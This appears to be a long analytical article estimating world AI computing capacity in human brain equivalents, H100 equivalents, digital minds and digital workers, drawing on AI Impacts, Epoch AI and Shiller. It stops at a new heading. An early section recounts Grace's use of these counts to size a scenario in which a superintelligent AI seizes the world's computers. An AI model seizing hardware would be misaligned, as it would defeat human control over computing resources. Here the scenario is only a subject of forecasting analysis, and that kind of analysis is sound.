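The estimates use different meanings of "equivalent", so their median is less of a compromise than it seems. Both 10^18 and 10^25 match Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating a brain, which probably takes far more computing than doing the brain's tasks. AI Impacts says it did not review the older estimates it lists, and that some do not look credible on the surface. It later added one by Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs and put the whole brain below 10^15. By that estimate, the world's computers in 2015 equaled more than 200,000 brains.

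### When hardware would match humanity

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) used the count to examine a familiar scenario in which a superintelligent AI seizes the world's computers and runs its own software on them. How frightening this is depends on how much thinking the hardware could support. Nobody knew how to turn hardware into general intelligence, so Grace used the brain's efficiency as a reference point, since the brain shows that this level is possible.

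At the median estimate, the AI would gain a few hundred or a thousand minds. Grace compared this to a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, which would be remarkable but would not overwhelm everything else going on in the world.

She then projected the count forward. The graph has lines for small, median and large brain estimates and for high and low hardware totals. In most of them hardware grows by 25% a year, and in the rest by 86%. The date when hardware matches humanity follows from a short formula:

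years from 2015 = log(world population × brain estimate ÷ hardware in 2015) ÷ log(1 + annual growth)

The table applies it to the larger hardware total and holds the population at 7.5 billion. The column for 10% growth is not in Grace's graph.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 86% growth | 25% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 2024 | 2038 | 2068 |
| 10^15 | 2029 | 2054 | 2105 |
| 10^18 | 2040 | 2085 | 2177 |
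| 10^25 | 2066 | 2157 | 2346 |

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *global computing capacity*, summarizes AI Impacts' result as a crossing "somewhere between now and the end of the 22nd century". AI Impacts' text doesn't give that range, but the range is a fair description of the graph. The early dates assume a low estimate of the brain's computing capacity and fast hardware growth, while the late ones assume a high estimate and slow growth. Grace considered the median estimate and slow growth most plausible, and under those assumptions hardware does not catch up within the fifty years she discussed.

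The growth rate matters as much as the brain estimate in determining when computing hardware catches up with human brains. Moving from the lowest brain estimate (3 × 10^13) to the highest (10^25) delays that date by 43 years if hardware grows 86% a year, and by 119 years if it grows 25% a year. AI Impacts calculated that growth since 2007 was between zero and 25% a year. At zero growth, hardware would never catch up, whatever the brain estimate.

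A smaller problem is that the graph's caption seems to have swapped the labels for high and low hardware, calling 2 × 10^20 "high" and 1.5 × 10^21 "low". At 25% annual growth, it would take nine years to get from the smaller figure to the larger. Grace warned that the exercise was "very sketchy and probably inaccurate" and that nobody should trust a projection of hardware growth fifty years ahead, although she preferred a sketchy projection to none.

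### Ratios without a brain estimate

Hilbert and López's comparison also implies a growth rate that does not depend on the brain estimate. If the world's general-purpose computers equalled one brain in 1999 and 64 in 2007, their capacity grew 64-fold in eight years, or 68% a year.

Their totals for all computers, including application-specific ones, allow the same comparison over a longer period. In the table, one instruction counts as one FLOP.

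| Year | Instructions per second | Brains at 3 × 10^13 | Brains at 10^18 | Growth over the previous seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 24 | 0.0007 | |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 750 | 0.02 | 31-fold |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 60,000 | 1.8 | 80-fold |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 6.5 million | 196 | 109-fold |

The two brain columns differ by a factor of more than 30,000 in every row, but both show growth speeding up, from about 63% a year in the first period to 87% in the second and 95% in the third. Comparisons within a single year are also the same in any unit. In 2007, for example, games consoles had about eighty times the capacity of supercomputers.

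The growth figures still depend on the hardware data. When Hilbert and López revised their sources between 2011 and 2012, their estimate of annual growth in general-purpose computing rose from 58% to 61%. The change was small because they used the same method for every year, so an error that affects all years equally cancels out.

AI Impacts' growth rate of 0–25% lacks this protection. It compares Hilbert and López's device count for 2007 with a spending estimate for 2015, so any error in the $3 price directly affects the growth rate. The range starts at zero only because AI Impacts had set its lowest total for 2015 equal to the total for 2007. AI Impacts found the apparent slowdown surprising and wondered whether Moore's law was ending for the price of computing. With Hall's price of $0.25, the same calculation gives growth of 38–65% a year, which removes much of the apparent slowdown.

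Hilbert and López also note that better algorithms let a computer of a given speed do more in 2007 than in 1986, so growth in instructions doesn't fully measure growth in what computers can do. They estimate that doubling an algorithm's speed is equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress. They could not include these gains in their totals, because nobody records which algorithms the world's computers run or how often. Later inventories can extend the hardware series, however. *Long-run electricity consumption in computing* (2026) tracks the number of computing devices from about 30,000 in 1975 to nearly 8 billion in 2022, by which time smartphones were the most common kind.

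Some modest claims about the size of the total also hold up. Grace's statement that the world's hardware amounted to less than 1% of humanity is true at every brain estimate in the 2015 table. But if hardware really cost $0.25 per billion FLOP/s, the lowest brain estimate gives 600 million brains instead of 50 million, and the statement is false. Even then, computers would have had less capacity than people. They would have had more only with that price, the higher spending figure and a brain estimate near 10^12, the lowest that AI Impacts (2015) found in print.

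## The H100 equivalent: a chip as the unit for AI computing

Analysts today mostly measure AI hardware in chips rather than brains. One H100 equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most popular AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A typical AI data center has around 100,000 H100e, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* Epoch AI chose the unit because readers understand a familiar chip more easily than a total of operations per second. People count in brains for much the same reason, but they can't look up a brain's speed as they can the H100's, which Nvidia publishes.

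Totals in H100e cover only chips built for AI. They leave out the PCs, games consoles and phones that made up most of Hilbert and López's general-purpose total, so they don't continue the series for 2007 and 2015.

### Two ways to convert a chip

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of sales since 2022, converts each type of chip by its peak speed at 8-bit precision:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's 8-bit operations per second)

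Google's TPU v7, for example, peaks at about 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second and the H100 at about 2 × 10^15, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because it believes that major AI laboratories now train models at that precision and that companies widely use it to run them.

The table gives the ratios for some other chips, calculated from the unit counts and H100e totals that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The power ratings come from the same data.

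| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 1,300 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| H20 (for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 | 2,700 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 1,200 | 470 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 1,400 | 550 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | 960 | 410 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 | 740 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 | 910 |

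AI 2027's compute forecast also uses H100e but defines it by Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export controls that multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length. The H100 scores about 15,800, which divided by 8 bits gives roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the same as the rating above. The two definitions agree for most chips.

The Epoch AI and AI 2027 definitions can give different values for a chip with no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed for such a chip. Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and has no faster mode. If Epoch AI still divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, the chip counts as half an H100e, while under AI 2027's definition it counts as a whole one.

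AI 2027 also counts only chips that score at least 4,000. This excludes the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. The H20 is rated at 0.15 H100e, which is a score of about 2,400. Excluding it barely affects the total, because the roughly 1.5 million H20s in Epoch AI's table add up to only 220,000 H100e.

### Working out sales from company accounts

Chip makers rarely disclose how many of each model they sell, so Epoch AI infers most of the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimate starts with the revenue from AI processors that the company reports each quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results, then divides each share by an estimated price per chip.

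The assumed price per chip is a weak point in this estimate. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. That revenue would equal 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Press reports support prices across most of that range, and some of the revenue comes from whole servers.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against round totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He put shipments outside China through October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300). The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its error on Blackwell matters more because each of those chips is worth 2.5 H100e. Huang's counts would raise the combined total from 10.7 to 11.6 million H100e. That difference of about 8% is small for an estimate built from revenue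 and press reports.

Google's numbers take more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google. It then divides that revenue by an estimated price per TPU, based on the cost of making one plus Broadcom's likely profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some volumes for its Trainium2 chip, and Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon ones.

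The top of most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. AI Impacts' figures for hardware spending in 2015 spanned a factor of five, before it converted spending into operations.

### From 15 million to 33 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put it at around 20 million. The difference is mostly one more quarter of sales, because the Nvidia accounts behind the January figure ended in October 2025 and the May figure is for the end of 2025.

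Both figures count chips sold, and buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install chips, and later that year it said weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale before the chips reach the data center, such as when it sells to a server maker. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, which probably matters little so far because most of the stock is new.

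A newer total has to be estimated. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity covers the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The rows of Epoch AI's January table up to June 2025 add up to 12.6 million H100e, and multiplying by 2.6 gives about 33 million by the middle of 2026. This total is approximate because Epoch AI may have revised the earlier rows since January. It again counts chips sold, so if chips start running one or two quarters after sale, between 20 and 26 million H100e would have been running.

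In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. A constant growth rate between those dates implies about 27 million in mid-2026, so sales are somewhat ahead of the forecast.

Press reports sometimes drop the word "equivalent". Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI "chips". This happens to be nearly right for 2025, since the January table contains about 21 million physical chips, equivalent to 18 million H100e. The two counts are now diverging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e.

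Epoch AI's best-known growth rate is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI estimated it by fitting a line to quarterly sales. It later split the period and found that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The slower rate is the better guide to the near future. Over three years, it multiplies the total by 16, compared with 36 at the faster rate.

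### The stock in brains

At 2 × 10^15 operations per second each, the stock of 20 million H100e can perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second, which is equivalent to 40 million brains if one brain equals 10^15 FLOP/s. The table also shows the conversion for Carlsmith's other three values.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 20 million H100e, dense | 20 million H100e, sparse | 33 million H100e, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
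| 10^13 | 4 billion | 8 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 80 million | 66 million |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 660,000 |
| 10^21 | 40 | 80 | 66 |

Nvidia's recent chips have two peak speeds, "dense" and "sparse". The sparse speed applies when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros arranged in a suitable pattern, which lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. For the H100, it is about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the dense speed, and datasheets often list this higher number. Most AI work doesn't meet the condition, so Epoch AI uses the dense speed.

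Using the sparse speed by mistake doubles every count of brains, which is a bigger change than the half-year of chip sales between the first and last columns makes. The mistake is less likely to affect a total in H100e, because the factor of two cancels if the analyst uses sparse speeds for both the chip and the H100. The total is wrong only if the analyst mixes sparse and dense speeds. Dividing a B200's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed, for example, makes the B200 seem to be worth 5 H100e instead of 2.5.

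Other assumptions lower the count. If only 12 million H100e are running, at 16 bits and 40% of their peak, they perform about 5 × 10^21 operations per second, or 5 million brains at 10^15 each. The sparse column lists 80 million for the same hardware and the same brain estimate.

Today's growth rates also change the answer to Grace's question of when hardware will match humanity. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 33 million H100e in mid-2026, it will equal 8 billion brains in late 2026 at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, in late 2031 at 10^15 and in late 2036 at 10^17. Each hundredfold increase in the brain estimate delays the date by five years, compared with more than twenty at the 25% growth that Grace thought most plausible.

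But such growth may not last ten years. Epoch AI expects companies' investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It says there is no guarantee that investment will keep growing rapidly after that, so the later dates are much less certain than the first.

### Memory, 4-bit arithmetic and an ageing reference chip

H100e measures only arithmetic, which is a problem for work that depends on memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e. Nvidia doesn't report their sales separately, so to estimate the total memory bandwidth of the chips sold, Epoch AI has to model the switch from the H100 to the H200 with a curve based on six public data points.

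The gap is widest for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already stored and adds about 1,000 more. The chip must keep reading the stored text, so slow memory leaves its arithmetic units idle. On this index, one GB300, which is a B300 installed in Nvidia's own server system, equals eight H200s. In H100e it equals about two and a half, so H100e understates the GB300's advantage at this kind of work by a factor of three.

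The index is also a model, and when Epoch AI tested it with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The comparison still casts doubt on AI 2027's claim that processing performance is a strong proxy for the capacity to run models. AI 2027 uses memory bandwidth instead when it estimates how many AI researchers a company could run.

Part of the newer chips' advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 have one. If halving the precision doubles the speed, a B200 at 4 bits performs about five times as many operations as an H100 at 8 bits. Epoch AI's conversion uses half that ratio. Whether the full factor of five is appropriate depends on how much work companies can do at 4 bits without spoiling the results, which datasheets don't show.

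Differences in software also make the unit less reliable, especially for comparing countries. Two chips with the same rating can perform very differently in practice if programmers have good tools for only one of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's conversion for lack of a better one, but warns that it omits both memory and software.

The H100 is also going out of use. By January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Fewer readers each year will have any experience of an H100, which weakens Epoch AI's reason for choosing it as the unit. Conversions to H100 equivalents are unaffected, because the chip's specification won't change.

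### Which questions need a chip

When the H100e total is converted to human brain equivalents, these errors matter less than the uncertainty about the brain. If the total were wrong by a factor of 3 for memory and low precision, 1.7 for chips awaiting installation and 1.5 for the sales estimates, all in the same direction, the combined error would be about eightfold. Moving the brain estimate from 10^15 FLOP/s to either end of Carlsmith's range changes the number of brain equivalents a hundredfold.

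That defense doesn't work for growth rates, because the brain estimate cancels out. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in the capacity to run agents is 4.2- to 5.1-fold, well above the 2.6-fold growth in H100e, so the index is better for forecasting how many agents companies can run. H100e is probably still better for training, where arithmetic matters more.

The brain estimate also cancels out of market shares. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But shares do depend on what the unit measures. For example, Blackwell chips made up 50% of peak computing capacity in mid-2026 and about 73% of the capacity for running agents.

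With the chip unit, readers can also judge whether a difference between two companies is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million). These intervals overlap so much that either company could have been ahead. SpaceXAI, at 551,000 to 700,000, was clearly behind both. Carlsmith's range for the brain would put OpenAI's capacity anywhere from 35,000 to 350 million brains, and a reader who saw only such ranges could not rank the companies.

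A count of brains is least useful for estimating electricity demand, because the estimate depends on how many of each chip there are, and you can't work that out from the count. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the number of each chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment. A total in H100e isn't enough either, because one H100e of capacity takes 410 watts in TPU v7s and 2,700 watts in H20s.

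## Shiller's digital minds: from computing capacity to a number of minds

Some forecasters start from a hardware total in H100 equivalents and try to estimate how many minds the hardware could run. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to do this for the years up to 2050. He defines a digital mind as an AI system whose observable traits make it a natural candidate for moral consideration. He lists five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system can qualify without having all five traits or being conscious.

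Shiller made one estimate from the likely demand for products such as virtual friends, and another from computing capacity:

number of digital minds = world AI capacity in FLOP/s × share used for digital minds ÷ FLOP/s per mind

This method divides total computing capacity into human brain equivalents, as usual, but it counts only part of the hardware and allows for minds that require less computing capacity than a human brain.

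In Shiller's worked example, the world has 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050 and uses 0.1% of it, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, for digital minds. If one mind takes 10^18 FLOP/s, that is enough for twenty thousand minds. Shiller writes "two thousand", but the figure he gives beside it in scientific notation is correct. All the units he considers later are smaller than 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, the same hardware could run 20 million minds.

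### Five scenarios for 2050

Shiller starts from the number of chips made in a year. Nvidia had announced sales of 3.5 million Blackwell chips, which he took to be about 60% of world output. That implies a world output of 5.8 million chips, though he gives a figure of about 5 million. His starting capacity is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Divided among 5.8 million chips, this is 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is close to the dense 16-bit speed of a B200.

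Shiller assumes that top chips last five to eight years. In his most conservative scenario, the industry keeps making the same number of the same chips each year, and total computing capacity levels off in the 2030s at eight times a year's output, or about 10^23 FLOP/s. In the other scenarios, each dollar buys more computing and spending on chips rises. The last two columns of the table show how many minds the capacity could run at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

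| Scenario | Gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Gain in yearly spending | Capacity in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Minds at a 0.001% share | Minds at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 330,000 | 3.3 billion |
| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 | 4 million | 40 billion |
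| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 3.1 × 10^27 | 31 million | 310 billion |

The gains don't fully account for the totals. In the moderate scenario, for example, multiplying 10^23 by the combined gain of 160 gives about half the capacity in Shiller's table. The gap is never more than a factor of 2.4, which is small compared with the factor of 30,000 between the lowest and highest scenarios.

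The lower scenarios already look too low for the near future. The moderate scenario has spending on AI chips reach about $1 trillion a year by 2032, but combined investment in chips and data centers is approaching that rate in 2026. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 10^24 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision in the spring of 2030. Shiller's figures for 2030 are 6 × 10^23 in the moderate scenario and roughly 10^24 in the highly optimistic one. The totals for 2050 are harder to judge because they depend mostly on when growth stops.

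Limited electricity might keep computing capacity from reaching the level in Shiller's moderate scenario. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could run about 10^23 FLOP/s of current chips, leaving out cooling, and that energy efficiency improves by around 40% a year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate for thirteen years, the period over which chips improve in the moderate scenario, 1% of today's electricity will run 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The scenario's full capacity would then need about 4% of today's electricity, which is a lot but probably not impossible.

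Nobody knows what share of this capacity digital minds will get. Shiller allows anything from 0.001% to 10%, though he concedes that these limits aren't particularly principled, and he thinks a share between 0.001% and 0.1% is most likely. The low end fits a world where a few mind-like systems supervise specialised tools that do most of the computing. A share of 10% might be reasonable if imitating the human brain turns out to be one of the best ways to build general AI, and if companies run their chips near peak speed. The share is measured against peak capacity, so chips that sit idle or wait for data reduce it.

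Combining the scenarios with the shares gives between 10^18 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s for digital minds. The top of that range is 300 million times the bottom, even without the uncertainty about how much computing a mind needs. In the counts for 2015, most of the uncertainty came from the brain estimate. Here, the hardware forecast and the share each contribute more uncertainty than the choice among Shiller's units, which differ by a factor of about 700 (or 1,000 if a mouse is included).

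### Brains, mice and language models

Shiller's most familiar unit is the whole human brain, for which he adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. He suspects that a mind needs less, because large parts of the brain regulate the body or handle sensation and movement. He considers the cerebellum, which contains a large fraction of the brain's neurons, mostly irrelevant to having a mind. People born with only one hemisphere can also function normally. He therefore suggests a tenth or a hundredth of the full figure, 10^14 or 10^13 FLOP/s. The one-hemisphere cases support only halving the cortex, so most of the reduction depends on a judgement about which other neurons a mind could do without.

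The unit could also be a smaller animal's brain. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the human number, so Shiller divides the human figure by a thousand and gets 10^12 FLOP/s. But his summary table lists 7 × 10^13 for the mouse. That would be a million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, compared with about 12,000 per human neuron, so the table is probably wrong.

Shiller expects language models to be a better guide than either brain, because developers are unlikely to base future systems on biology. Even small models can do many things that would defeat the cleverest animals. They lack agency and consistency over time, but he thinks this may be due to their design and training, and more computing might not be what they need. He treats the processing of 100 tokens as one second of a mind:

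FLOP/s per mind = 2 × number of parameters × 100 tokens per second

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and each takes about two operations per token. Shiller applies the rule to two of Meta's models, because developers of the leading commercial models don't publish the details. Llama-3 405B has 405 billion parameters:

2 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 100 = 8.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s

Shiller gives 8 × 10^14 in both his text and his table, ten times what the rule in his footnote gives. The corrected figure means the model needs about a twelfth as much computing as a human brain, rather than almost as much, which puts it near his estimate for the thinking part of the brain. His figure for the smaller model, Llama-2 7B, is 1.4 × 10^12, which matches the rule. He thinks a model of that size might be enough if developers keep improving small models and connect them to databases and other tools.

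To show how much the unit matters, Shiller imagines that digital minds use 10^24 FLOP/s in 2045. The table shows this total and 0.1% of his moderate capacity in 2050, each divided by each unit.

| Unit | FLOP/s per mind | Minds from 10^24 FLOP/s | Minds from 0.1% of moderate capacity in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10^15 | 1 billion | 33 million |
| Llama-3 405B, as Shiller has it | 8 × 10^14 | 1.3 billion | 41 million |
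| Part of the brain needed for a mind, upper figure | 10^14 | 10 billion | 330 million |
| Llama-3 405B, corrected | 8.1 × 10^13 | 12 billion | 400 million |
| Mouse brain, as in Shiller's table | 7 × 10^13 | 14 billion | 460 million |
| Part of the brain needed for a mind, lower figure | 10^13 | 100 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10^12 | 710 billion | 23 billion |
| Mouse brain, as in Shiller's text | 10^12 | 1 trillion | 33 billion |

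A total of 10^24 is generous, since it would be 3% of the world's capacity in 2045 in the moderate scenario. Shiller thinks the likely maximum is 0.1%, and the total falls below that only in the highly optimistic scenario. His own summary uses the moderate scenario, shares of 0.01% and 0.1%, and either a whole brain or Llama-2 7B. It gives 60,000 to 400 million minds in 2030 and 3 million to 20 billion in 2050. The slips about Llama-3 and mice don't affect these ranges.

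The weakest part of the language-model unit is the rate of 100 tokens per second, for which Shiller offers no argument. Epoch AI estimates, as described below, that a person thinks at about 8 tokens per second. At that speed Llama-2 7B needs 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, close to Hall's Minsky standard, and every count based on a language model would be twelve times as high.

### Demand for digital minds

These counts are all of minds running at the same moment, but most products would run only when someone wanted to use them. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so hardware that can run one mind continuously can serve 28 friends if their owners talk to them at different times. A virtual researcher might work nonstop at ten times human speed and so need as much hardware as ten minds running at human speed. Capacity for 33 million minds is therefore enough for more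 than 900 million friends or 3.3 million researchers.

Shiller's demand estimate counts these products directly. He considers more than a dozen uses and, for each, runs a simulation with a range of values for when a good product appears, how many people might want one and how quickly they adopt it. For robot pets, he assumes a 50% chance that nobody ever makes a viable product. If someone does, he assumes that it arrives between 2028 and 2032, that 0.25–2% of potential customers adopt it at first and 10–30% eventually do, and that owners have an average of 1.2 robot pets each.

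Adding up the medians for all uses gives 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is much higher, 12 billion. Much of the difference comes from virtual employees and researchers, because companies may well do that work with software that doesn't resemble a person. If a use is more likely than not to produce no minds, its median is zero and it adds nothing to the sum of the medians, but it can still add billions to the mean. The median of the total is probably higher than 1.34 billion, since at least one of these unlikely uses may produce minds. Shiller's upper estimate of 91 billion is too high, because it requires every use to reach the top of its range at once.

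The next table shows what share of the moderate capacity in 2050 these populations would need.

| Digital minds in 2050 | Time active | Share needed at 10^15 FLOP/s per mind | Share needed at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | 6 hours a week | 0.15% | 0.0002% |
| 1.34 billion | always | 4% | 0.006% |
| 91 billion | always | 280% | 0.4% |

Shiller therefore thinks capacity will rarely be the limit. People want a limited number of friends and assistants, and most of these can be switched off most of the time. If demand outgrew the hardware, customers would pay for more chips and companies would move existing chips to the more profitable use. He also points out that the industry has supplied enough processors for half a century.

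The argument is convincing for small models. It is weaker if a mind needs as much computing as a brain, because running 91 billion such minds continuously would need almost three times the moderate capacity. Shiller replies that a world with tens of billions of virtual employees might well spend $5 trillion a year on chips, as in his highly optimistic scenario. Research, unlike friendship, could also absorb almost any amount of computing, so the limit on demand doesn't apply to every use.

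### Counting workers by their tokens

For economic questions, the amount of work that AI systems do may matter more than whether they resemble minds. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many human workers would match the output of OpenAI's GPT-5. They divided the number of tokens the model produces in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day.

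They estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first started from computing capacity. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100e for running its models, which at 5–30% of peak speed provide about 10^25 FLOP a day. If GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, it can produce between about 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from usage and gave a similar result. ChatGPT handles 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and other customers add a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

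A person's tokens are harder to count. People think far more than they write, so Denain and colleagues used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives roughly 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought, so they also used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. Matching an eight-hour day therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

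Combining both methods, they estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The central estimate is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The post's subtitle, however, reads "tens of millions".

Other writers have used different rates. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that an AI worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 a second for 160 hours, and arrives at 6.8 million workers worldwide. The table applies several rates to the same 19 trillion tokens.

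| What counts as a worker | Tokens per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed for 8 hours | 240,000 | 79 million |
| METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| 100 tokens a second for 8 hours | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| METR's tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Shiller's language-model mind, running all day | 8.6 million | 2.2 million |

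One of the methods behind the worldwide figure of 6.8 million divides the roughly $90 billion that AI providers earn in a year by the cost of a worker's tokens. This method has the same problem, because that cost depends on the rate at which a worker produces tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a worker who produces 57.6 million a month costs $576 a month. One who works at human thinking speed costs $48, so the same revenue pays for twelve times as many workers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking the number of tokens that AI systems use to do a person's day of work. That would be more useful than estimating the speed of thought again, since people can measure it on real jobs.

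Epoch AI also compares its estimate with a count of brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 10^25 FLOP a day amounts to about 116,000 brain-equivalents, which the post rounds to 100,000 and describes as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But that estimate, 7 million, is only 60 to 70 times larger. Both the factor of 500 and the subtitle would fit an estimate of about 50 million, perhaps from an earlier draft. The post also compares brains that run all day with people who work for eight hours. If the brain-equivalents also ran for eight hours a day, the same computing capacity would supply about 350,000 of them, and the estimate of 7 million would be 20 times larger.

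### Better software, same brains

Software can change how many workers a chip equals, but not how many brains. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve, so one H100 equals two experts. It also equals two brains, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and 8-bit precision. If a new model needs half as much computing for the same tasks, the chip will equal four experts but still only two brains.

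*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Suppose OpenAI kept the same chips for two years and used all of this gain to do the same work with less computing. The chips would still perform 10^25 FLOP a day, or 116,000 brain-equivalents, but the number of workers would rise from 7 million to 21 million after one year and 63 million after two.

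The real rate may be higher. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Cheaper hardware explains part of this. If chips' performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, the remaining fall is roughly ninefold a year, which reflects better software, smaller models and changes in profit margins. Price data can't separate these factors, so ninefold is better treated as an upper estimate of the software gain.

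A count of workers doesn't capture every software improvement either. The count rises when a model uses fewer FLOP per token, because the same chips then produce more tokens. But if a model needs half as many tokens to solve a problem, it does twice as much work with the same number of tokens, and the count doesn't change if an analyst still allows 240,000 tokens per worker. The rates based on METR's tasks do reflect this kind of progress, if someone remeasures them for each new model.

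### One worker at which job?

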